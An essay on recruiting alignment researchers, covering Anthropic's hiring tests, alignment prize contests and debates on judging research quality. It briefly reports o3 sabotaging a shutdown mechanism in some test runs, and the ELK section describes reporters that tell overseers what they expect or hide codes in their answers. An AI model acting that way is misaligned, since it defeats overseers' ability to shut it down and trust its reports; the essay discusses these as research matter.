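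The more closely a test resembles common work, the more likely it is that a model was trained on something similar. So he turned to unusual puzzles, modelled on the programming games of the company Zachtronics. Candidates write programs for an imaginary machine with a tiny instruction set and try to use as few instructions as possible. They get no tools for seeing what the program is doing, so they also have to decide whether to spend time building some. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than the designer did could still beat the model.

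Hume regrets the loss of realism, but it may not have made the test much less valid. A set of unfamiliar puzzles is probably closer to a mental ability test than to a work sample. Sackett and colleagues found that these two kinds of test predict job performance about equally well on average, though this may not hold for performance engineers. The new test also has more separate problems, so luck on any one of them should matter less.

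Early results for the puzzles are encouraging. Scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of the team's most capable engineers beat every candidate so far. But a test that only confirms what is already on a CV adds little. The original test was most valuable for people whose CVs showed almost nothing, and there is no public evidence yet on whether the puzzles identify such people.

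### Have newer models beaten the puzzles?

Nobody appears to have published a result on the puzzles for any model after Opus 4.5. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), published at the end of October, still describes the puzzles as the latest version of the test and Opus 4.5 as the model that failed them.

There is reason to doubt that the puzzles are still too hard for Anthropic's models. On the original test, Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5 in its best run. The original test is a different task, and some of the gain may come from published solutions. But the second version lasted only months, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since January. Anthropic could easily run each new model on the puzzles and report whether it passed, without revealing the puzzles.

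### What applicants may use AI for

Anthropic's general rules for applicants have become less strict. In February 2025, its application forms asked people not to use AI assistants at all, as Urdiales Antelo (2025) reported in *AI Startup Anthropic Doesn’t Want Candidates to Use AI When Applying*. By July 2025 the rules varied by stage, as set out in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*:

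- In written applications, people should produce the first draft themselves and may then use Claude to improve it. They may not have it write their answers or invent experience.
- In take-home tests they may not use AI unless Anthropic says so, as it does for performance engineers.
- Anthropic encourages them to prepare for interviews with Claude.
- During live interviews they may not use AI, again unless Anthropic says otherwise.

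The rule for written applications is the hardest to check, because Anthropic sees only the final text. Live interviews are easier to control, but candidates can still prepare for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, Anthropic puts candidates through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching from anonymous employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

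Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on several Claude products, dropped coding interviews for his own team in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic eliminó las entrevistas de programación porque Claude resuelve mejor las pruebas* (2026), he used to find them a weak but useful predictor of success, but no longer does. He has not settled on a replacement. For now he looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking.

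A working prototype used to show that the person who made it had the skill to build one. Now that almost anyone can produce one in a weekend with Claude, it is a weaker signal of that skill, as Spence's theory predicts. It may still show whether the person chose something worth building, but managers may disagree about that.

Most technology employers still use tests. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, cited by TechSpot, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test with the initial application. Around 70% had moved these tests to supervised or in-person sessions to stop candidates from using AI. A principal engineer at Google would rather watch candidates work with AI coding tools.

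Supervised sessions are harder to run for a fellowship such as MATS, which receives thousands of applications and can penalise only the cheating it detects. Anthropic and OpenAI set some MATS applicants a five-hour exercise that is also a take-home engineering test, so it may lose its value in the same way unless the companies keep changing it.

### What is left to test when code is cheap

Performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty of work. Hume lists difficult debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to check that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler. He says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The first version of his test began with a bug for candidates to find. The second put less weight on debugging, which is now a large part of the job.

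A simulator can give an indisputable count of clock cycles, but no program can give a similar score for whether a design will still make sense in a year. An experienced engineer has to judge that, and the answer depends on the rest of the system, which a candidate can't learn in two hours.

Checking is a little easier to test, because an employer could plant ten errors in a long program written by Claude and count how many a candidate finds. But a model may find them too, and the errors that cause the most trouble at work are often ones nobody would have thought to plant.

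Managers at Anthropic are already trying to hire for these skills. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that managers put increasing emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical knowledge and implementation. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that in 2024 managers mentioned a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical roles. By 2026, the rate had tripled to about 15%.

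Two of the study's four authors work for Anthropic. The study shows what managers say they look for, not whether they can recognise it. If managers judge autonomy mainly by past work, the change will favour experienced candidates. Juniors' share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* reports. The graduates the original take-home test helped Anthropic find would now be competing for a much smaller share of the jobs, with less opportunity to prove themselves by writing code.

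## Prizes and contests as a way to find researchers

An organisation that wants to find researchers outside its own circle can publish a problem and pay for the best answers. Entrants need no degree or reference, because the judges assess only the submitted work. The organiser doesn't have to decide in advance who might be good at the problem, whereas it would have to if it followed proposals to pay famous mathematicians to work on alignment. A contest may produce useful research even if it leads to no hires.

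In Spence's terms, a prize is a good signal if strong researchers can write a winning entry with much less effort than weaker ones. That depends on whether the judges can recognise a good entry and whether strong researchers enter. Four alignment contests have published enough to check both, though nearly all the figures come from the organisers.

| Contest | What entrants had to do | Entries | Prizes | Prize money |
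|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | Publish any new idea about alignment | 99 in four rounds | 17 | $60,000 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | Propose a way to train an AI to report what it knows | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Find a task that larger language models do worse | 99 | 11 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Write about one of two alignment problems | 118 | 7, plus honourable mentions | $61,000, without the mentions |

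### An open question

The AI Alignment Prize had the broadest scope. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) invited technical, philosophical or strategic work of any length, as long as it was new and public. Paul Christiano paid for the prize and had the final say. In the rules, his judging was described only as subjective.

The first round went better than the organisers had hoped, and they tripled the prize money to $15,000. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, named six winners in *Announcement* (2018). Four already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Foundational Research Institute, both organisations in the field. The other two had no affiliation.

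The prize produced some work that might not have appeared otherwise. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first prize, said that his post had been in a drafts folder for months, 20% written, and that he would probably not have finished it. The prize also got him writing in public. But he already worked at MIRI, so he was not discovered through the prize.

Participation in the AI Alignment Prize fell sharply after the second round. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds. (It gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the rounds add up to $60,000.) The prize money per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, when four of the ten entries won a prize. If money had been the main attraction, the number of entries should have risen too.

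Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in *Announcement*, their post on the fourth round. Slepnev thought that people rarely work for the mere chance of money, and that the prize lacked prestige. Several readers gave another reason, that there was little point in competing because the winners seemed to be professionals who would have done the work anyway. One reader looked through 16 awards and found no winner with a full-time job or project outside alignment.

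One winner, Alexander Turner, partly disagreed. He was taking courses and doing research on molecule design when he worked on the idea behind his third-round entry. He spent five to ten hours a week on it for a few months, often while walking or bored in class. Turner is the kind of person a contest should find, and he later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. But he said that the second round had discouraged him, and that he would probably have stopped if the prize had been his only motive.

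The discussion changed Slepnev's mind about the format. He concluded that beginners need small, gradual rewards and that a steady subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

### Counterexamples as a marking scheme

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, set one narrow problem and published the objections that an answer had to overcome.

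*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* introduces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and its owners watch through cameras. They want to train the AI to say truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond. This is difficult because someone may have tampered with the cameras.

ARC's version has two parts. A "predictor" watches the video and forecasts what the cameras will show next. To do this well, it may have to work out that a robber has replaced the diamond with a picture of one. A "reporter" then uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those:

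- A direct translator reports what the predictor knows. If the diamond has gone, it says so.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the fake is convincing, it says that the diamond is safe.

An entrant had to propose a training method that would produce the translator and not the simulator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed proposals with a game that it also uses in its own research and describes in its report on the problem. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world in which the method fails. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely.

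Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that the breaker could already use. For example, the translator may be far more complicated than the simulator, so that any training method that favors simple solutions picks the simulator instead. The predictor may foresee tampering that looks entirely innocent to people. Tampering may also be impossible to discover after it happens.

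To win, a proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or include an argument that some of them could not occur together. A proposal that did not solve the problem could still win at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that was either especially promising or required a new idea to defeat. The largest prize it paid was $20,000.

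The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how each main type of proposal was judged. Three of these types show what separated an honourable mention from a prize.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose two videos look the same, but the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other. The simulator answers "yes, it's there" both times, while the translator gives different answers. The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick a story that fits the video, then answers according to that story. Its answers vary, but they have nothing to do with what happened. The breaker's reply relies only on features already on the list, so the best such proposals received an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

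A second group of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that help another AI with a task that requires the reporter's information, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be of little use for this. The breaker's first reply is that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this was nearly always possible and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this reply defeated. Better proposals restricted the reporter to short answers and checked them for consistency. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in answers about facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

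Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change suddenly. Marks imagined a series of robberies in which the thief puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, a little faster each time. The camera just catches the screen going up on the ninth attempt and misses it on the tenth. The two robberies are almost identical, so the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answer flips because a person would notice the ninth robbery and miss the tenth. The breaker's counterexample supposes that the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" is then a tiny change inside the predictor but represents a large change in the world, so an honest translator has to flip too. The proposal won a prize because this counterexample was new.

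ARC found a counterexample to every main type of proposal, so a prize meant that the entrant had understood a difficult problem, anticipated nine objections and made an expert find a tenth. This is a demanding test of understanding and more transparent than most hiring decisions, because entrants can read the counterexample and check whether it applies. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, for example, agrees that ARC found the biggest flaw in its proposal.

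But the scheme still relied on judgment. One group of proposals failed for a reason similar in structure to a listed counterexample but not identical to it, and ARC was unsure whether that deserved a prize. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The test could also become harder over time, since ARC might publish new counterexamples that all later entries had to overcome. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 8 of the 25 people who entered the first round received rewards. Over the whole contest, about one proposal in six won a prize.

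ARC also underestimated how similar the entries would be. Most of them explored approaches it had already considered. This is disappointing for research but encouraging for recruitment, because it means outsiders could reach full-time researchers' ideas within a few weeks. ARC said that one of the contest's main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

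### Entries that judges can run

The Inverse Scaling Prize went further towards an objective measure. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The organisers wanted tasks where larger models do worse, because these tasks might reveal that training teaches models something harmful. In one winning entry, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends with "heavy". Larger models are more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder".

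In the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants sent at least 300 test questions, along with results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by finding a quirk of the models they had practised on. For the winning tasks, the organisers also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, and these people agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

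NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered $250,000 in total, including a grand prize of $100,000. Every entrant faced the same test, whether an unknown student or a famous professor. The test could show that larger models did worse, but not that this mattered. The judges awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and nothing higher, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would have serious consequences in the real world.

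The measurements also had gaps. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* noticed that the right answer in one logic task always seemed to be "yes", which would let a model get full marks by always giving that answer. Several of the trends reversed when other researchers ran the tasks on PaLM, a larger model from Google. The reversals show that a result can be correct when the judges check it but be a poor guide to the next generation of models, though this doesn't make the winners less skilled.

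The AI Alignment Awards kept the judging subjective and aimed explicitly at beginners. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* asked for essays of up to 500 words on one of two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off. The organisers planned for junior researchers to screen the essays if many arrived. Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, three established alignment researchers, judged the final round.

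Some readers doubted that machine learning researchers would take the panel seriously. One skimmed the publications of the four judges announced at the start and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference. Another, who had worked on the shutdown problem for years, thought that two of the judges held a minority view of alignment and might undervalue less radical proposals. He also considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved. The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these problems, and that the problems were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria.

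*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* includes a judge's comment on each of the seven winners. Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of one aspect of the problem. Awarding a prize for that might make sense if the contest is meant to find researchers rather than solutions. Another prize went to a paper on using language models to write tests for language models. One of its four authors, Ethan Perez, was already well known in the field. He had advised the contest, so the organisers gave the money to the other three.

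### More recent contests

ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, openly used a prize for recruitment. In *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, it offered $50,000 for the best contribution to its mathematical research agenda by October 2023 and said that winners might receive a research job. This suits a small organisation because the judge is also the future employer and knows what work it needs. But if a winner doesn't want to work on that agenda, other employers may find the prize hard to interpret.

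In 2025, a research non-profit ran a bounty for new examples of AI agents pursuing goals that nobody intended. It sought behaviour like that of OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 out of 100 test runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The bounty received 295 submissions and paid for nine. As with the Inverse Scaling Prize, judges could run an entry to see whether it worked.

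The UK AI Security Institute chose grants instead of prizes for its Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It asked 101 applicants for a full proposal and funded 60. A grant round can therefore also reach people the funder doesn't know, and it pays them before they do the research. But the judges assess a plan and the applicant's record rather than finished work, which puts people without a record at a disadvantage.

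### What became of the winners

If contests identify talent, winners should go on to do better research than entrants who narrowly missed a prize. No organiser appears to have published such a comparison. The public evidence consists of individual careers, and it is mixed.

Some winners were new to the field and stayed. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics when he won $20,000 for his ELK proposal, and he later joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Adam Jermyn, who shared an ELK prize, came from astrophysics and also moved to Anthropic. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who won the largest of the AI Alignment Awards, has continued to publish on the shutdown problem. These people might have entered the field anyway, and the prizes may have helped only the winners themselves, not employers, see that they were good at the work.

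Many other winners were already known. The ELK list includes Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of MIRI. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* adds that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. The success of established researchers is some evidence that the judging was sound, but it also means that the number of winners greatly overstates how many people the contest discovered.

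At least three people won money in two of the contests, which is weak evidence that the contests measured something stable. John Maxwell won in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize and Demski in the fourth, and both won again in the ELK contest. Thane Ruthenis won in the ELK contest and then in the AI Alignment Awards. If winning were mostly luck, repeat winners should be rarer, unless the same people entered every contest. But the judges belonged to a small community with similar tastes, so they may all have favoured the same style of thinking.

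ARC could easily carry out a better test by comparing the research that its prize winners and the people with honourable mentions have done in the more than four years since the awards. It gave 32 prizes to proposals that it needed new counterexamples to defeat, and 24 honourable mentions to proposals that its existing counterexamples defeated. If the prize winners have done clearly better research, the marking scheme identified something that matters. The researchers making the comparison would have to not know which group each person belonged to, because a prize can itself bring opportunities.

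### Do young prize winners become the best researchers?

Other fields have held contests for long enough that researchers can follow the contestants through their careers. The contest closest to research is probably the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which teenagers attempt six problems over two days for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule looked up the later publications of people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

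Each additional point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Over ten points, that compounds to around 30% more publications and 55% more citations. Gold medallists were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. These results are remarkable because each country sends at most six contestants, all of them exceptional, and differences between exceptional people are usually hard to measure.

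Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from poor countries later published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. A contest can therefore identify people whose ability would otherwise go to waste, but it can't supply the university place or salary they need afterwards.

Arne Güllich and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in a review in *Science* (2025). They combined data on nearly 35,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers, and found that the best young performers and the best adult performers are largely different people. In chess, for example, nearly 90% of the world's top ten adults had not been in the top ten as juniors.

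The two findings are compatible because Agarwal and Gaule start with young contestants and ask how they did later, while Güllich and colleagues also look back at how top adults did when young. Suppose 100,000 children play chess seriously, ten of them eventually reach the adult top ten, and only one of those ten was also in the junior top ten. Then 90% of the top adults were not top juniors. Yet a top junior had a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the adult top ten, compared with about 1 in 11,000 for each of the other children. Top juniors were more than a thousand times as likely to succeed, but most of the top adults still came from the other group because it was so much larger.

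For an employer, a prize is therefore good evidence of a researcher's ability, but not having won one is only weak evidence against it. A field that hired only contest winners would probably get good researchers but miss most of the best ones.

Güllich and colleagues also report that world-class adults had usually practised several disciplines when young and progressed more slowly at first than performers one level below them. If this applies to research, a contest aimed at newcomers would favour people who specialise early over those who will eventually do better. But the comparison covers only people already near the top, and patterns within such a selected group can be misleading.

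### Why contest winners might look worse at Google

Contest results can be a misleading guide to how well someone will do a job. In a 2015 lecture, Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, said that the company had tried to predict employees' performance from what it knew when it hired them. To his surprise, having won programming contests predicted worse performance. He suggested that contest winners are used to working fast, while the job rewards people who slow down and check that their work is right.

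That may be true, but the same result could appear even if winning a contest were a strong sign that someone would be good at the job. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 have won a contest. Half of the winners would be good at the job, compared with 20% of the others. The interviews are mostly programming puzzles, which contest winners solve quickly whether or not they would be good at the job. So the company hires 80% of the winners who would be good at it and 60% of those who would not. Among the other applicants, it hires 40% of those who would be good and 5% of the rest.

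| | Applicants | Good at the job, of all applicants | Hired | Good at the job, of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 100 | 50% | 70 | 57% |
| Others | 900 | 20% | 108 | 67% |

Contest winners are two and a half times as likely as other applicants to be good at the job, but among employees they are less likely than their colleagues to be good at it. Many weak candidates pass the interviews because they are good at puzzles, while people without that advantage have to be strong in other ways to get hired. Range restriction usually only weakens a correlation, but here selection has reversed it.

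If this is what happened at Google, the company should have given puzzles less weight in its interviews, but turning contest winners away would have been a mistake. The correlation may also have been due to chance. Norvig later wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that it came from a small early dataset and disappeared once Google had more data. He concluded that if you look at enough rare characteristics, some will appear to predict performance by chance, and you can always make up a story about why.

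### What judges can't see in an entry

Programming contests and the Olympiad set problems that take minutes or hours and have solutions the examiners know. Alignment contests lasted weeks or months, which is still short compared with a two-year research project that includes failed attempts. Someone with one lucky idea may also submit as good a proposal as someone who could have ten more like it, and the judges see only the finished entry, not how its author got there.

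The Inverse Scaling Prize gave first-round entrants reviews and results on several models, then let them improve their work and enter it again. Two of the four first-round winners submitted better versions. An employer could learn something about persistence from how entrants respond to such criticism, though only from those who choose to continue.

A contest with a narrow question also can't test whether people choose good questions. ARC had chosen the problem, explained why it mattered and listed what made it hard, so its entrants needed ingenuity but little of the research taste that many mentors say they want. A contest can test taste by letting entrants choose the question, but outsiders then can't check the judging. The AI Alignment Prize did this, and its judges had to compare a taxonomy of the ways targets go wrong with a proof about learning agents. The result depended on what Christiano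 found valuable.

Entrants who lose put in a considerable amount of unpaid time. Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on his ELK proposals, including the time he needed to understand the problem. If the average proposal took 20 hours, the 197 proposals took about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. ARC's $274,000 comes to an average of about $70 an hour, which is a reasonable wage, but entrants who received nothing did most of the work. Like volunteering, contests favour people who can spend their evenings on work they probably won't be paid for.

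Entrants benefit from taking part. Karnofsky said he had achieved his aim of understanding ARC's report well enough to criticise it, and one reader of *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* was glad that the contest had forced them to read more about alignment. ARC also promised to answer clarifying questions and to tell people whether a rough outline might qualify, which is feedback that job applicants rarely get.

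Language models make contests harder to judge and their results less informative about entrants. All four contests in the table opened before most people could ask a chatbot to write a plausible research proposal. Slepnev already considered time the main burden of the AI Alignment Prize when it had ten entries. An open essay contest today could attract thousands of fluent entries, and an expert would need to read each one closely to identify the bad ones. Contests whose entries judges can run have less of this problem, since a program can reject most of the failures. Even then, a winning entry no longer shows how much of the work the entrant did, so an employer would want to talk to the winners or give them a paid trial before offering a job.

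## The argument that employers cannot tell good alignment work from bad

Mentors' ratings, references and contest prizes are useful only if established researchers can recognise good alignment work. Some people in the field doubt that these researchers can. If the doubters are right, better hiring tests would not help much, because nobody could check whether the people who pass them go on to do good work.

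### Buying what you can't judge

John Wentworth, a judge for the AI Alignment Awards, describes the basic problem in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

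Wentworth criticizes the plan to have AI models do alignment research, but his argument rests on what happens when people hire other people. Buyers who don't understand a problem don't know what to ask for and may misunderstand the answer. They also can't tell an expert from someone who is merely confident. Wentworth thinks they are at least as likely to hire someone who is equally clueless, or who hides the difficulties, as they are to hire a real expert. They often don't notice that they have failed, so they can't learn from it.

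He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that a car company run by people with bad taste can't fix its ugly cars by hiring a great designer, because the managers would first have to recognise one. Looking at portfolios won't help them if they can't tell which designs are good. Graham thought that awards and previous jobs mostly reflect fashion and contacts.

Wentworth recommends that buyers learn more about the problem themselves. He expects even incomplete knowledge to help, so some employers could judge alignment work better than others even if none are fully expert.

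### Why easier problems might take over

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that the field has drifted towards problems on which people can show progress. He imagines two computer science graduates who each join a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although it is very hard to measure how much his work reduces the danger from AI.

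If funders renew only the grants that produce a visible result, they could drive newcomers away from hard problems, even if every funder thinks those problems are more important. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. In any year, each person has a 4% chance of a visible result on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easier one. After one year, about 2 people would be left on the hard problem and 30 on the easier one. After two years, about 18 would remain on the easier problem and probably nobody on the hard one.

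Wentworth adds that many newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder intervenes, because they see no way to start. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which in his view attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the skill and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and he would recruit physicists into a largely separate community.

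Wentworth admits that this kind of selection does not show that the easier problems are the wrong ones, but *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that they are. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer thought the essay was mostly a complaint that other researchers' taste differed from Wentworth's. Another reviewer thought the essay was right about recruitment and about people avoiding hard problems.

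Wentworth's remedy also has the weakness he sees in everyone else's. He reports that physicists quickly find ways to approach the hard problems, but an approach may not lead to progress, and a funder who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether it will. A reader compared theoretical alignment research to string theory, where physicists still disagree about whether some beautiful mathematics is worth funding, since no experiment has settled the question.

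### Would it help to pay famous scientists?

An employer who can't judge alignment researchers could instead hire people whose ability nobody doubts. One person who replied to Wentworth in 2023 mentioned the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao, and thought the field had either failed to recruit him or never tried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejects the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He gives three reasons why a famous scientist might do poorly:

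- They proved their talent in a field where people quickly find out whether a result is right, and they may do worse without that feedback.
- They chose a field where others could easily see their talent, even if it was more needed elsewhere.
- Alignment requires some further ability that Yudkowsky can't describe or teach. It is rare, so most of them probably lack it.

He concludes that nobody can expect great alignment work from such people just by paying them $5 million each, because they would not know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the problem and familiar with the literature.

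Whether the plan is worth its cost may therefore depend on how soon funders can recognise success. Suppose $1 billion pays for 200 scientists at $5 million each over five years, and four of them (2%) make a major contribution. Each contribution then costs $250 million. If funders could identify the four after one year and stop paying the rest, the total would fall to $216 million, or $54 million per contribution. If nobody ever recognised the four, their work would be lost among that of the other 196.

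Yudkowsky thinks the last case is the realistic one. He writes that the field lacks a "recognition function" to distinguish real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. Coefficient Giving alone plans to give more than that in 2026. MIRI's May 2025 update of the essay repeats both claims but omits the passage about famous scientists. MIRI shortened that whole part, so the omission doesn't show that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

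By his own standard, a core alignment researcher is somebody who could have written his list of dangers without being prompted. No employer can test for this, because nobody can now prove that they would have written the list if he had not published it. He says that finding and fixing the list's mistakes takes the same ability. People can still try that, but somebody has to judge whether they have succeeded. A critic also pointed out that no other field requires this, and that people can work on climate change without having discovered it themselves.

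Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for large payments to people who have already done good work. A funder would still have to recognise good work, but could wait several years to see whether it held up. The researchers would need money to live on until then.

### The argument in four steps

Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's arguments fit together as follows.

1. There is no agreed result to check alignment work against. Nobody has an AI system far more capable than people, so nobody can see whether a method would control one.
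2. Feedback comes late or not at all. A method may work on today's models and fail on much stronger ones, and if that failure were catastrophic, nobody would be left to learn from it.
3. The judges owe their positions to the same standards. Today's senior researchers are the people whose early work impressed funders and older colleagues, so agreement among them may only show that they have similar tastes.
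4. Employers therefore pay for whatever looks like alignment work, and applicants learn to produce it.

Hiring can continue even if neither researchers nor employers know which research is good, since the market in Akerlof's model collapses only when sellers know more than buyers. The growth in jobs, fellowships and papers is therefore not evidence that employers can tell good research from bad.

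The third step is easier to test than the others, because if people in the field share the same taste, they should give similar marks. At MATS, reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans agreed only weakly with mentors' ratings. Mentors and reviewers were judging different things, but the weak agreement still suggests that the field doesn't have one uniform taste. This should not reassure employers, because when judges disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

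### Applicants whose work is hard to show

Some applicants have the opposite complaint, that they may be good at the work but can't prove it. In 2023, a software engineer who wanted to do alignment research full-time described this problem. Funders and employers want evidence before they pay anyone, and the usual advice is to publish ideas. But the engineer was reluctant to do so, fearing that some of them could help companies build more capable AI. Detailed notes on technical reading would be safe to publish but would mostly show diligence. The engineer claimed to be best at learning quickly, noticing things and generating ideas, and wished somebody would create a test of the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs.

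Original work can also take years to produce anything that others can assess. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the finished theory. This delay matters most for would-be Connectors, whose main contribution is new ideas.

People often reply that someone capable of a major contribution could usually make a smaller one that outsiders can check. Einstein, for example, completed a doctorate around the time of his most famous papers. When a critic made this argument online to an applicant with an unconventional alignment proposal, the applicant listed a doctorate in computer science, several patents and experience leading a machine learning team. The critic said this was more than they had expected.

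The reply is reasonable about general ability, and an employer with a thousand applications needs some first filter. But patents and a doctorate do not show that the proposal is any good. They also take years to obtain, and by Yudkowsky's argument they favour people who like problems with quick feedback.

Applicants who don't want to publish an idea can show it privately to an experienced researcher, if they know anyone suitable, which could earn them a calibrated reference. Darwin and Einstein each sent thousands of letters, so colleagues could probably follow some of their work before publication. Secrecy is also common in other industries. Someone who had screened candidates for both financial trading and AI research found the AI candidates easier to screen, because traders' previous work is usually confidential, but thought hiring involved a lot of guesswork in both fields.

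### Is checking easier than producing?

Jonathan Paulson replied that Wentworth's argument proves too much. No one, including Tim Cook, could do all the thinking needed to design an iPhone, yet Apple makes iPhones that work. Paulson explains this by saying that people can often confirm that work is right much more easily than they can do it.

Wentworth instead thinks that buying expert work usually succeeds because the buyer could have done each piece, only wants to impress people who know no better, or is buying something standard. Patients are bad at judging treatments, but doctors have some idea of what should work and can notice when a colleague gets it wrong. Wentworth also thinks Steve Jobs basically could have done any single part of the iPhone's design, but this is a guess, and it is hard to believe that Jobs could have designed the phone's radio chips.

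They also discussed a slow, buggy app that Wentworth's uncle had commissioned for his septic tank business. Simon Fischer objected that the uncle did not need to know how to program to notice these problems. Wentworth agreed, but answered that his uncle would have needed to know how to program to choose a competent developer, and did not have the money to keep trying.

An employer hiring researchers may likewise recognise a bad paper and still not know whom to hire. Money can make up for this when failures are easy to see. If one developer in five is competent, a customer who can pay ten of them, chosen at random, has an 89% chance of getting at least one good app. If the customer can't tell which app is good, the extra attempts don't improve the chance of picking a good one.

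Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed three conditions under which people without expertise can buy difficult work: they can easily see whether it succeeded, they can offer a large enough reward, and some group of experts can do it. President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to offer $500 million to any American organisation that put astronauts on the moon. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but his doctors had no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. Wentworth mostly accepted this. DirectedEvolution agreed with him that nobody can yet verify a solution to alignment as a whole, but thought people could check some parts of the work.

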